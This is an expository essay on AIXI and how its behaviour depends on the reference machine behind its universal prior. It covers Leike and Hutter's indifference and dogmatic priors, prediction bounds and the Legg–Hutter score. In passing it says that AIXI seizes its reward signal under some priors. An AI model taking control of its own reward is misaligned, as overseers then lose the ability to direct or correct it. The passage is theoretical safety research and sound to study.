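# How AIXI's behaviour depends on its universal prior, and which safety conclusions survive a change of prior

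## AIXI, its prior and the reference machine

AIXI is a mathematical model of a general-purpose agent with unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to describe how an agent should act to collect as much reward as possible when it knows only that some program could produce its world. AIXI combines two older ideas. It predicts using Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so researchers use it as an idealisation. AI safety researchers use it to study what a very capable reward-maximiser would do, for instance whether it would take control of its own reward.

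AIXI measures the simplicity of a world by the length of the shortest program that produces it, which depends on the machine that runs the program. AIXI's definition doesn't specify which machine to use. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that some choices make the agent misbehave drastically. So a claim about what AIXI would do may hold for every choice of machine or only for a particular one.

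### The agent and its environment

The agent interacts with its environment in discrete time steps. At step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal.

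A policy, written π, is a rule that maps each history to the next action. An environment, written ν, is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept, given the history and the action just taken. The agent does not know the true environment, written μ. In this theory, the next percept may depend on the whole history, most of the environment's state may stay hidden, and there may be traps that no action can undo. Much of ordinary reinforcement learning theory assumes there are no such traps.

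An endless stream of rewards can add up to infinity, so the theory multiplies the reward at step t by a discount γₜ and requires the discounts to have a finite sum. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in an environment is then its expected discounted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 as well:

V(π, ν) = expected value of (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …) ÷ (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

After a history h, the same formula applies to the remaining steps, with probabilities conditional on h. The usual discount is geometric, γₜ = γ^t for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of the weight, and the agent is close to indifferent about anything later. Setting every discount after some step m to zero gives the agent a finite lifetime.

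If the agent knew μ, it could plan by finding the policy π with the highest V(π, μ). It does not know μ, so it needs a way to average over the possible environments.

### The universal prior and AIXI

A universal Turing machine can run any program. The reference machine, U, is a fixed choice of one such machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on U. For an environment ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that prints ν's position in a list of all the environments in the class.

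The class contains every "lower semicomputable" environment, meaning one whose probabilities some program can approximate with estimates that only rise towards the true values. This includes every computable environment. Because programs can run forever without printing anything, the probabilities of the possible next percepts may sum to less than 1. A probability assignment with such a shortfall is called a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter mention that the missing probability can be read as the chance that the environment ends or that the agent dies, but they treat it mainly as a technical device.

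A universal prior gives every environment in this class a positive weight w(ν), with weights that sum to at most 1. The standard choice is w(ν) = 2^−K(ν), so that each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The universal mixture, ξ, is the weighted average of all the environments:

ξ(percepts, given actions) = Σ 2^−K(ν) · ν(percepts, given actions), summed over every ν in the class

A second construction gives the same prior up to a constant factor. It runs U on the agent's actions and a stream of fair coin flips in place of a program, and assigns a percept sequence the probability that U's output begins with it. Short programs are more likely than long ones to appear among random bits, so they dominate here too.

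AIXI is the policy that maximises V(π, ξ). According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with these weights, though AIXI does not collect the highest reward in every environment. The paper also says that the prior is not arbitrary, because it follows from first principles. That is fair for the prior's form, which combines Ockham's preference for simple explanations with Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the data. But the value of 2^−K(ν) depends on the choice of U, which neither principle determines.

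### Two environments and one update

As a toy example, suppose there are two buttons, left and right, and only two environments, A and B. Each press gives a reward of 1 or 0.

| Environment | Chance that left pays 1 | Chance that right pays 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Let K(A) = 2 and K(B) = 3. (Real environments need far longer programs.) The weights are 1/4 and 1/8, or 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling to sum to 1. For simplicity, suppose the agent maximizes only its expected next reward. Under the mixture, pressing left gives a reward with probability 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.5, and pressing right with probability 2/3 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43, so the agent presses left.

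If the reward is 0, Bayes' rule multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave this outcome and divides by the probability the mixture gave it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) write the general update in this one-step form in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. The new weight is 2/3 × 0.4 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.53 for A and 1/3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.47 for B. Pressing left would now be rewarded with probability 0.46 and pressing right with probability 0.53, so the agent switches to right. An agent that looked further ahead would also consider what it might learn from each press.

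On a different reference machine, the shortest program for A might take 5 bits and the one for B only 2. The rescaled weights become 1/9 and 8/9, and the agent starts with the right button, which it expects to give a reward with probability 0.82. Its first move has changed even though the buttons and the agent's design are the same. In this example the difference soon disappears, because each button has a different chance of giving a reward under A than under B, so any press is evidence about which of them is true.

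### Why prediction survives a change of machine

For a pure forecaster the washing out is a theorem. It starts from the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity: for any two universal machines U and U′ there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

The proof puts an interpreter for U′ in front of a program written for U′, so that U can run it. The interpreter's length is the same for every program, so the shortest description on U is at most that much longer than the shortest one on U′. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

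Troiani and Murfet (2026) state in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that the Solomonoff distribution on U gives every string at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that any other machine gives it, where ℓ is the length of that machine's code on U. Since the other machine may itself be universal, the distributions of two universal machines stay within constant factors of each other on all strings, however long. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, point out how strong this is by comparing it with coins, where even a slight bias rules out any such constant. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time gives a run of 1,000 heads about 400 million times the probability that a fair coin gives it, and the factor grows without limit as the run gets longer.

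A bound on errors now follows in a few lines. Suppose some program of length K prints the data, an infinite sequence of bits, and the forecaster always guesses the bit with the higher probability under its mixture.

1. At the start, the mixture gives the whole true sequence a probability of at least 2^−K.
2. Each time the forecaster guesses wrong, the true bit had a probability of at most 1/2. The probability of the true sequence so far therefore falls by half or more.
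3. That probability can never drop below 2^−K, so there is room for at most K halvings, and hence for at most K errors.

If a sequence has a 300-bit program, the forecaster makes at most 300 errors in predicting it, however long the sequence runs. On a different machine that needs a 200-bit interpreter to run the same program, the bound is 500. Both bounds are finite, so the forecaster eventually stops making errors on either machine.

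The guarantee is weaker for random data, because even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will make errors. Leike shows that if this forecaster expects to make E errors, the Solomonoff forecaster expects to make at most K ln 4 + √(2EK ln 16) more, where K is the complexity of the true distribution. With K = 100 and E = 10,000, that allows about 2,500 extra errors, or 25%. With E = 1,000,000, it allows about 24,000, or 2.4%. A change of machine alters K by at most c, so as E grows, the extra errors still shrink towards zero as a share of the total.

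How reassuring this is depends on the size of the constant. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor that learns under one machine's prior and then receives data weighted by another's. Its guarantee keeps the same form, but the prior weights can differ by a factor of up to 4^c. For an interpreter of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, that factor is already around 10^60. Leike reasonably concludes that Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run even on a terrible machine, but that any guarantee about a finite period depends on the choice of machine.

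For prediction, the dependence on the reference machine is a constant, though possibly a huge one. Recent papers appear to disagree about how much the machine matters. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) holds that the choice matters little, provided everyone agrees on one machine and that machine has short programs for the standard constructions. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the existing literature as making induction highly dependent on the machine, but part of the evidence it cites is Leike and Hutter's result, which concerns agents that act rather than only predict.

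### Why acting is different

A forecaster sees the next bit whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the action it took, not what another action would have led to.

Suppose again that there are two buttons, and that environments C and D each have half the weight. In both, pressing left always gives a reward of 0.5. In C, pressing right always gives 0.9. In D, pressing right once leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever, which is called hell in the literature. The true environment is C.

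Pressing left forever is worth 0.5. Pressing right is worth 0.9 if C is true and 0 if D is, so 0.45 on average. Trying right later gives a weighted average of 0.5 and 0.45, so the best policy under the mixture is to press left forever, whatever the discount. Each press of left gives a reward of exactly 0.5 in both environments, so the weights stay at one half each and the agent never receives evidence against D. If C is true, the agent loses 0.4 per step forever, whereas if D's weight had been below 4/9, it would have pressed right on its first move and received 0.9 per step from then on.

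The agent acts optimally under its prior and makes no Bayesian error here. The prior determines what the agent does because the agent never receives evidence that could outweigh it.

What AIXI does learn is the value of its own behaviour. This is on-policy convergence. For any policy π and any true environment μ in the class, the difference

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h)

goes to 0 as the history h grows, with probability 1, if the agent follows π. The proof that Leike gives runs as follows. The mixture contains μ with weight w(μ), so it gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 then applies: when one distribution dominates another in this way, its forecasts of the entire future converge to the other's. And if two forecasts of the future nearly coincide, so do the expected rewards that one computes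 from them.

This proof uses only one property of the prior, which is that w(μ) is above zero. Every universal prior has this property, so on-policy convergence holds on every reference machine. The prior does affect the speed of convergence. Meulemans and colleagues cite a bound on the total prediction loss that is proportional to log(1/w(μ)), or to K(μ) with the standard weights.

The theorem requires μ to be in the class. AIXI itself is too hard to compute to belong there, so a world that contains a second AIXI may fall outside the guarantee, as Meulemans and colleagues note. A more important limit is that the theorem guarantees convergence only "if the agent follows π", so the agent's forecast for its own policy can converge to the truth even when that policy is very bad. In the example with C and D, the agent's forecast for its own policy is 0.5, which is exactly right from the first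 step. Its forecast for the right button is 0.45 when the truth is 0.9, and it stays wrong forever.

### For every prior, for some, or for one built to order

Researchers in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies K and its relatives, have long dealt with the free choice of universal machine by proving theorems that hold for every such machine and stating numerical results only up to a constant factor. McQueen and Müller describe this practice, and their description seems right for work on prediction and compression. Algorithmic Idealism, a theory of first-person experience that one of them defends and the other disputes, likewise counts as predictions only the claims that hold for every universal machine. Claims about AIXI have often been made without checking whether they depend on the machine, and Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no general invariance theorem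 for AIXI.

The check is easy to state. Take a claim of the form "AIXI does X" and ask which universal priors make it true.

- **Every universal prior.** The proof uses only the positivity of the weights, or it uses K in a way that survives the addition of a constant. Such a claim is prior-independent. The error bounds for prediction are of this kind, and so is on-policy convergence.
- **Some universal priors.** The claim needs a further condition, and the useful thing is to find out what the condition is. "The agent discovers that the right button pays 0.9" is true when hell has a weight below 4/9 and false when it has more.
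- **Only a prior built for the purpose.** Somebody designed the prior to bring X about, and its definition mentions X or something very close to it.

Building a universal prior that favours a chosen environment is not hard, because universality requires little more than a positive weight on every environment in the class. Leike and Hutter prove that if ξ is any universal mixture whose weights a program can approximate from below, and ρ is any environment in the class, then 0.01ξ + 0.99ρ is also a universal mixture. Every environment still has positive weight, but ρ now has at least 99% of the total.

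Mathematically, a claim about some priors and a claim about a purpose-built one are both existence claims, and distinguishing them is a matter of judgement. An agreed notion of a natural reference machine would make the distinction clearer, but nobody has found one. The distinction still affects what one may infer. If a purpose-built prior makes AIXI do nothing, it is a counterexample to the general claim that AIXI explores its environment, and appealing to AIXI's optimality does not change that. It does not show that AIXI would also do nothing on a reference machine chosen for other reasons. Likewise, a proof that an agent is safe under one carefully chosen prior applies only to that prior until somebody shows how far it extends.

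## Two priors that make AIXI indifferent or obedient

Whether AIXI explores, learns which actions bring reward, and then takes them depends on its reference machine. Leike and Hutter showed this with short constructions of two universal priors designed for the purpose. Under the indifference prior, every policy is optimal, so AIXI has no reason to prefer a good action to a bad one. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI follows a policy that the prior's designer chose in advance, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so.

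### A machine that scrambles the actions

The indifference prior is for an agent with a finite lifetime m, which gives no weight to rewards after step m. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. An ordinary reference machine U takes a program p and the agent's actions and prints percepts. The new machine U′ treats the first m bits of its program as a scrambling string s, uses them to alter the first m actions, and passes the result to U:

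U′(s p, a₁a₂…aₜ) = U(p, (a₁ ⊕ s₁)(a₂ ⊕ s₂)…(aₜ ⊕ sₜ))

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", so the action flips if the scrambling bit is 1 and stays the same if it is 0. From step m + 1 on, U′ does not change the actions. U′ is still universal, because it can run any program for U when m zeros are put in front of it.

The prior comes from feeding U′ with random bits, as in the coin-flip construction of the universal prior. Each of the 2^m scrambling strings then has probability 2^−m, so for a string of actions a,

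ξ′(percepts, given a) = Σ 2^−m · ξ(percepts, given a ⊕ s), summed over all strings s of m bits.

For a fixed a, as s runs through all its values, a ⊕ s takes each possible action string exactly once. The sum is therefore the unweighted average of ξ over all 2^m action strings, which does not depend on a. So under ξ′, nothing the agent does during its lifetime affects its observations or rewards in that lifetime. All policies have the same expected reward, so all of them are optimal. With more than two actions, the same argument works if U′ numbers the actions and adds a random number to each, modulo the number of actions.

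Suppose AIXI has a lifetime of one step and, under U's mixture, action 0 has an expected reward of 0.9 and action 1 has an expected reward of 0.3.

| Action the agent takes | Expected reward if s₁ = 0 | Expected reward if s₁ = 1 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

AIXI's definition does not specify how to break ties. If the tie-breaking rule favours action 1, AIXI takes the action it would have valued at 0.3 on the original machine.

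### Why experience does not break the tie

A longer lifetime doesn't help the agent learn which action gives more reward, because each step has its own scrambling bit, and the bits from earlier steps carry no information about the next one.

A toy case shows how odd the result is. Suppose U's mixture contains only two environments, P and R, with equal weight. In P, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives 0. In R, both actions always give 1. The true environment is P, without any scrambling, and the tie-breaking rule picks action 1 for the first ten steps, so AIXI receives ten rewards of 1. These rewards were certain under R but had probability 2^−10 under P with random scrambling. The weight of P therefore drops to about 0.001, and AIXI is now nearly sure that both actions give a reward of 1.

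Then the rule picks action 0 and the reward is 0. That rules out R, so AIXI now knows that it is in P and can work out that all eleven scrambling bits so far were 0. But the twelfth bit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, so AIXI expects a reward of 0.5 from either action. On the original machine, it would have taken action 1 at every later step after seeing that single 0.

This does not contradict on-policy convergence, which concerns the limit of an infinite history. The hypothesis that all m scrambling bits are 0 has positive weight, and each step of the example doubles its share among the remaining strings. That share reaches 1 only at step m, when the agent's lifetime ends.

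Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. Every program on it is longer than m bits, and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m steps, its later actions reach U unscrambled and the theorem fails. The first m actions still make no difference, because the same sum removes them from the forecast of everything that follows. Pure prediction has a similar weakness, since the bound of K errors guarantees nothing about the first m guesses when K is greater than m. The indifference prior is therefore a weak objection to claims about the long run. But it does show that, for an agent with a known lifetime, one cannot derive any preference between actions from the fact that its prior gives every environment some weight.

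### An environment that punishes disobedience

The dogmatic prior needs no finite lifetime, and it changes the original prior in a much simpler way. Choose any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ (with weights that a program can approximate from below), and a threshold ε between 0 and 1. Then define an environment ν by two rules:

- While all the agent's actions match π, ν produces percepts with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them.
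- From the first action that differs from π, ν produces a blank observation and a reward of 0 forever. This is hell.

The environment ν belongs to the class, because a program can run π to check for deviations and can approximate ξ from below. (This is why π has to be computable.) The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Like any such blend of a universal mixture with an environment from the class, ξ′ is itself a universal mixture.

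Suppose the agent has followed π throughout some history h. Then ν and ξ gave h the same probability, and by Bayes' rule the weight of ν is now

½ν(h) ÷ (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε),

which leaves ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. These are the same proportions as at the start, so the agent's confidence in ν does not move at all while it obeys.

Let V be the expected future reward of π under ξ after the history h. The agent compares two options.

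1. If it keeps following π, it expects V under ν and V under ξ, so V overall.
2. If it deviates, it expects 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Overall that is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

The action that π prescribes is therefore the only optimal one whenever V is above ε. The second step assumes that the first deviation would bring the highest possible reward forever. Because this is an upper bound on the value of disobeying, the agent will in most cases keep obeying even when V is somewhat below ε.

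The agent still learns about everything else in the ordinary way, because the mixture ξ contains all the usual environments and their weights shift as percepts come in. Only the relative weight of "the world is as ξ describes it" and "the world is as ξ describes it, but leaving π leads to hell" stays fixed.

This first version of the proof relies on ξ being a member of the class it averages over, which is peculiar to AIXI's setting. Leike later gave a version without this requirement. It gives every environment in the class a twin that behaves identically under π but sends any other policy to hell. It then moves nearly all of each environment's weight to its twin, so that the twins have weight 1 − ε and the originals ε, and the comparison gives the same result. Leike and Hutter say the problem affects any Bayesian agent whose environments respond to its actions, if one can reweight the prior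 freely.

### The inert agent

The agent is a household robot that can send any command to its motors. Let π be "do nothing", which leaves the motors off, and let ε = 0.01. The robot's prior gives ν a weight of 1/1.01 ≈ 0.990 and ξ a weight of 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.0099.

Suppose the robot's owner gives it an average reward of 0.05 while it stands idle and would give it 0.95 for washing the dishes. The robot soon learns to expect 0.05 for standing idle. It values any movement at no more than 0.0099, so it stays where it is. After a million idle steps, it still expects 0.05 for standing idle and still values any movement at no more than 0.0099.

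Watching others does not help either. Suppose the robot's camera shows a second robot receiving a reward of 0.95 for washing dishes. Even if ξ then assigned probability 1 to the first robot receiving the same reward, the value of moving would be 0.0099 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0094. The observation fits ν equally well, because the world also looks ordinary under ν until the first robot moves.

This prior is still universal, and the old machine's programs need only about seven extra bits on the new one. Leike and Hutter use the same example to show that some universal prior makes "do nothing" nearly the most intelligent policy by a well-known measure.

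Leike describes another way to get an inactive agent, one that doesn't involve hell, using AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXI*tl* considers only programs that come with a proof, up to a certain length, that they never overestimate their policy's value, meaning the reward it will earn. At each step it runs these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. Leike constructs a reference machine that first spends some time searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If it found one, it would output an estimate of 2, which is impossible because values never exceed 1. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine behaves exactly like an ordinary one. But a proof that a program never overestimates its value would also prove that the search never succeeds, and hence that arithmetic is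 consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so no program passes the test, however much time and memory AIXI*tl* has, and it has no policy to follow.

### Would AIXI not soon learn that it is not in hell?

A post on the forum LessWrong, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, explains the result with a simpler example. There are two environments, Heaven and Hell. In both, the output "0" earns a small reward ε, and the agent can find out which one it is in only by risking another output. If the prior makes Hell more than 1/ε times as likely as Heaven, AIXI outputs "0" forever.

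One reader objected that AIXI with this prior "will quickly learn that it's not in Hell". The real world would not give a reward of exactly ε for each "0", so weight would soon shift from both Heaven and Hell to other environments. This is a fair criticism of the example, because the reward that Hell specifies for obedience is wrong.

The same reader then repaired the example with an agent that only prints "I am stupid". In the repaired version, hell assigns the same probabilities as a standard universal mixture to every observation while the agent prints this sentence, and it gives reward 0 forever after any other output. This is essentially Leike and Hutter's ν. Since ν and the standard mixture predict the same observations as long as the agent obeys, an agent that is wrong about ν can't discover its mistake while obeying, however much data it collects.

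The belief is also fragile. If the robot moved once and then observed anything other than a blank percept with a reward of 0, the weight of ν would drop to zero and the robot would act on ξ from then on. Another participant proposed a learning phase in which operators override the agent's controls and force it to try various outputs. This would work against ν as defined above, but a designer who knew that the learning phase lasts N steps could define ν to punish deviations only after step N. The forced actions would then provide no evidence against ν, and the proof would still hold. The first reader added that a prior might favour a world just like ours except that lots of good things happen if the sun blows up, which no sensible learning phase would test.

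The example only superficially resembles Pascal's mugging, the puzzle in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dominates a decision, though several participants compared the two. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and the agent gives hell a probability of 99%. One suggested remedy for the mugging, ignoring all probabilities below 10^−9, therefore doesn't change the dogmatic agent's behaviour.

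Someone else asked whether the agent was doing anything wrong, since an agent that may be in hell has good reason to be careful. The reply in the thread was that the agent should follow its prior, and that the problem is the artificially high probability it assigns to hell.

### Any behaviour can be optimal

The dogmatic agent can still stop following π when V falls below ε, but the designer can delay this for any number of steps by making ε small enough. Only finitely many histories of up to k steps can occur under π, and V is above zero for each, because ξ always includes some environment that fits the history and gives high rewards afterwards. If ε is below the smallest of these values, AIXI follows π for k steps whatever happens, even if every reward so far has been 0.

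Leike and Hutter derive from this that AIXI can imitate any computable policy π as closely as one wishes. For example, with γ = 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the weight, so an AIXI that copies π for those steps earns within 0.01 of what π earns in every environment, computable or not.

The result is stronger for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. The policy π no longer has to be computable, because a finite table can list all the actions it would take. So for every policy over m steps, some universal prior makes it the only optimal one. The indifference prior, by contrast, is a single prior under which all policies are equally good.

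AIXI therefore seizes its reward signal under one universal prior and leaves it alone under another. The existence of these priors is no reason to think either behaviour is likely.

Meulemans and colleagues extend the point to several agents in a shared world. They prove that for any such world, and any choice of one deterministic policy per agent, there are beliefs that make the combination a subjective equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs and nothing that happens ever contradicts those beliefs. For example, each agent may expect a disaster if it departs from its policy. They do not prove that these beliefs come from universal priors.

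They contrast this with repeated games in which the players see every move and know the payoffs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved that in such games, play in a subjective equilibrium always matches play in some Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to what the others really do. This need not hold when agents are uncertain about the rewards. A Bayesian agent has a motive to explore, since information can raise its later rewards, but Meulemans and colleagues note that this motive is often too weak to overcome a belief that exploring would be catastrophic.

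### Bandits, loops and a predictor worse than chance

Leike and Hutter find that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI fail even on simple problems, including each of the several standard kinds they examine.

In a bandit problem the agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms, each with a fixed distribution of rewards. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any arm whose expected reward is above zero. If one arm has an average reward of 0.05 and another 0.95, a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 is enough to keep AIXI on the worse arm once it has learned that arm's average reward.

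In a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, AIXI can get stuck in any loop that yields some reward. For example, it might keep walking round one room of a building because it occasionally finds a coin on the floor. The same is true if it observes only part of the state.

Sequence prediction is the most surprising case, because universal priors are so good at it. The agent guesses the next bit of a sequence and receives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Its average reward is 1/3, which is less than the 1/2 expected from random guessing but well above ε, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior guesses as π does.

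AIXI does badly here even though it understands the sequence. The reward after each guess reveals the bit, and by on-policy convergence AIXI comes to forecast its own rewards correctly. It can be almost certain that its next guess will be wrong and still make it, because it assigns 99% probability to a world in which the other guess leads to hell.

### When AIXI disobeys

The proof guarantees obedience only while V is above ε. Suppose the inert robot's owner gives it no reward for standing still, and use Laplace's rule of succession in place of ξ. After n steps with k rewards of 1 and the rest 0, the rule gives an expected reward of (k + 1)/(n + 2) for every later step. With no rewards, V is 1/(n + 2). If ε is 0.01, V falls to ε after 98 steps, and the robot may move from then on. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee lasts for about a million steps.

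The owner also has to be consistent, because if the idle robot receives a reward of 1 every fifty steps, V settles near 0.02 and the robot never moves. The reader who proposed the "I am stupid" agent similarly observed that, with a small enough ε, stray rewards from cosmic rays hitting the hardware could keep the agent obedient.

Leike and Hutter mention an exception for agents that care only about the next reward, which they describe as too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter. Such an agent does succeed in sequence prediction. If it has learned that π's next guess is almost certainly wrong, obeying π is worth about 0 and deviating is worth about 0.0099, so it deviates. It then receives a reward of 1, which had probability zero under ν, so it stops believing in hell. An agent with a long horizon has 1/3 to lose at the same moment, because it also counts the correct guesses π will make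 later.

The underlying theorem appears in Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. If a program of length K prints the sequence, an AIXI with a horizon of 1 makes at most a constant times 2^K errors. Each error rules out at least one of the programs short enough to have misled the agent, and there are only about 2^K of those. This bound is far weaker than the forecaster's bound of K errors. Hutter suspected that the true number was closer to K but could not prove it. Under a dogmatic prior, with Laplace's rule again standing in for ξ, the agent first deviates after about 100 wrong guesses when ε is 0.01, and after about a million when ε is one in a million.

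The exception does not carry over to bandits. An agent with a horizon of 1 on the arm that pays 0.05 still stays, because it expects at most 0.0099 from switching. In sequence prediction, such an agent can disobey because obedience sometimes earns it nothing.

A horizon of 1, where the agent considers only its next result, would be a poor remedy in any case. Hutter gives the example of an agent looking for the lower of two unknown numbers, each equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. It tries the first and finds a 2. The other has an expected value of 2.5, so with a horizon of 1 the agent chooses the first number forever, even though the other has a one in four chance of being a 1.

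Leike and Hutter note that the dogmatic prior cannot work in ergodic Markov decision processes, a broad class of problems in which the agent can always return to any state, whatever it has done. If the prior covers only such processes, and the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages, the Bayesian agent's performance converges to the best possible. None of these processes contains a hell, so no prior over them can make the agent expect one. AIXI's class does include hells, because it contains every computable environment, and they are among the simplest.

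## When the measure of optimality depends on the prior

The inert robot from the previous section earns 0.05 per step when it could earn 0.95, but it is still optimal by AIXI's definition, because no policy has a higher expected reward under its prior. Researchers have tried several other definitions of optimality under which AIXI would be the best possible agent. The best-known definition is also used as a measure of intelligence.

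### The Legg–Hutter score

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score, written Υ, takes the value of a policy in each environment and averages these values with the weights of a universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), summed over every ν in the class

This sum equals V(π, ξ), the quantity that AIXI maximises, so AIXI has the top score whenever the agent and the test use the same prior. That holds for every universal prior, but only by definition, because each prior defines both its own test and its own AIXI.

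All scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the class contains both hell and heaven, which gives a reward of 1 forever whatever the agent does, so no policy can get 0 in every environment or 1 in every environment. A policy that minimises expected reward, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister, has the lowest score. Replacing every reward r by 1 − r turns minimising reward into maximising it, so scoring that low is as hard as scoring high, and a very low score does not indicate incompetence.

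No program can compute AIXI, but a program can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for the first k steps in a table, if k is large enough.

Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Ockham's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which studies decisions made with missing data, supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Ockham's razor. This objection would apply even if everyone agreed on a reference machine. Leike and Hutter's results, by contrast, concern only the choice of machine.

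### Opposite scores for the same agent

Leike and Hutter use an environment in which the first action decides everything. Action α leads to heaven and action β leads to hell. They give this environment a weight of 0.999 and an ordinary universal mixture ξ the remaining 0.001, which makes another universal mixture. On the resulting test, every policy that starts with α scores above 0.999 and every policy that starts with β scores below 0.001. Nothing the agent does later can change its score by more than 0.001. (An agent that flips a coin for its first action scores about one half.)

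This test is enough to give AIXI a score near zero. If AIXI with the prior ξ starts with β, it scores below 0.001, while a program that prints α forever scores above 0.999. If AIXI starts with α, the designer of the test swaps the two actions. More generally, with weights of 1 − ε and ε, AIXI scores at most ε and the best score is at least 1 − ε.

The same test can give any policy a near-maximal score. Let α be "do nothing". The inert robot now scores above 0.999, and since no policy reaches 1, it is within 0.001 of the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter prove their version of this result, for computable policies, with the dogmatic prior. Their method takes more work, but it can make inaction the only optimal choice for as many steps as the prior's designer likes, whereas on the heaven-or-hell test every policy that starts by doing nothing scores above 0.999.

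It is harder to keep the test fixed and spoil the agent by changing its prior. An AIXI that starts with the heaven-or-hell prior takes α, and from then on it acts just as it would under ξ. If it is in heaven, all later actions are equally good, so only ξ can favour one over another. On the original test, this agent loses no more than a bad first move costs. Lasting damage takes a dogmatic prior:

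1. Choose a computable policy whose score on the test is within ε/2 of the minimum. A table of the twin sister's actions for the first k steps will do, if k is large enough.
2. Build a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI copy this policy until the remaining discounts are too small to matter, so that the two scores differ by less than ε/2.

This AIXI scores within ε of the minimum. The prior is purpose-built, since its definition specifies the bad behaviour step by step.

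These results are consistent with the invariance theorem. The theorem's constant c only adds to a forecaster's errors, but it becomes a factor in the score. Each weight on the new machine is at least 2^−c times the old one, so a policy that scores 0.9 on one machine is guaranteed only 0.9 × 2^−c on the other, which is about 0.0009 when c = 10. The heaven-or-hell test needs no larger constant, since a weight of 0.001 corresponds to about ten bits. Because the score never exceeds 1, a longer run can't make a factor of a thousand negligible.

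One could fix a reference machine by convention and compare agents on it. The comparison would be well defined, but choosing a different machine could reverse the ranking.

### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality seems to avoid the problem because its definition contains no weights. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. If another policy beat AIXI in this sense, its weighted average reward would be higher than AIXI's, which is impossible because AIXI maximizes that average. The argument needs only positive weights, so the result holds for every universal prior.

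Leike and Hutter showed that every policy, not only AIXI, is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Their proof gives each policy π a "buddy environment" that rewards π and punishes its rival. The rival does worse than π there, so it can't do at least as well everywhere.

1. The two policies must differ at some point that matters for the rewards. So there is a history h, which both can reach with the same actions, after which they act differently.
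2. Let the buddy environment first produce the percepts in h, whatever the agent does. If the agent's next action is the one π would take, the environment pays 1 forever. Otherwise it pays 0 forever.
3. Both policies earn the same rewards up to the end of h. After that, π earns 1 at every step and the rival earns 0.

The rival therefore does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

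A program for the buddy environment needs to contain only one finite history and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not. The environment also needs only finitely many hidden states, so the result holds in much smaller classes of environments too. For example, a robot that washes dishes cannot Pareto-dominate one that does nothing, because in some environment the owner forever rewards a robot that stands still at the first step and never rewards one that does anything else.

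"AIXI is Pareto optimal" is thus a prior-independent claim that says nothing in AIXI's favour. AIXI's twin sister is Pareto optimal as well.

Hutter also used a stronger notion, balanced Pareto optimality, which lets gains in one environment make up for losses in another. A policy has this property if no other policy has a higher average value across all environments, weighted by the prior. This is equivalent to having the highest Legg–Hutter score. The weights rule out most policies, but they also make optimality depend on the choice of universal Turing machine.

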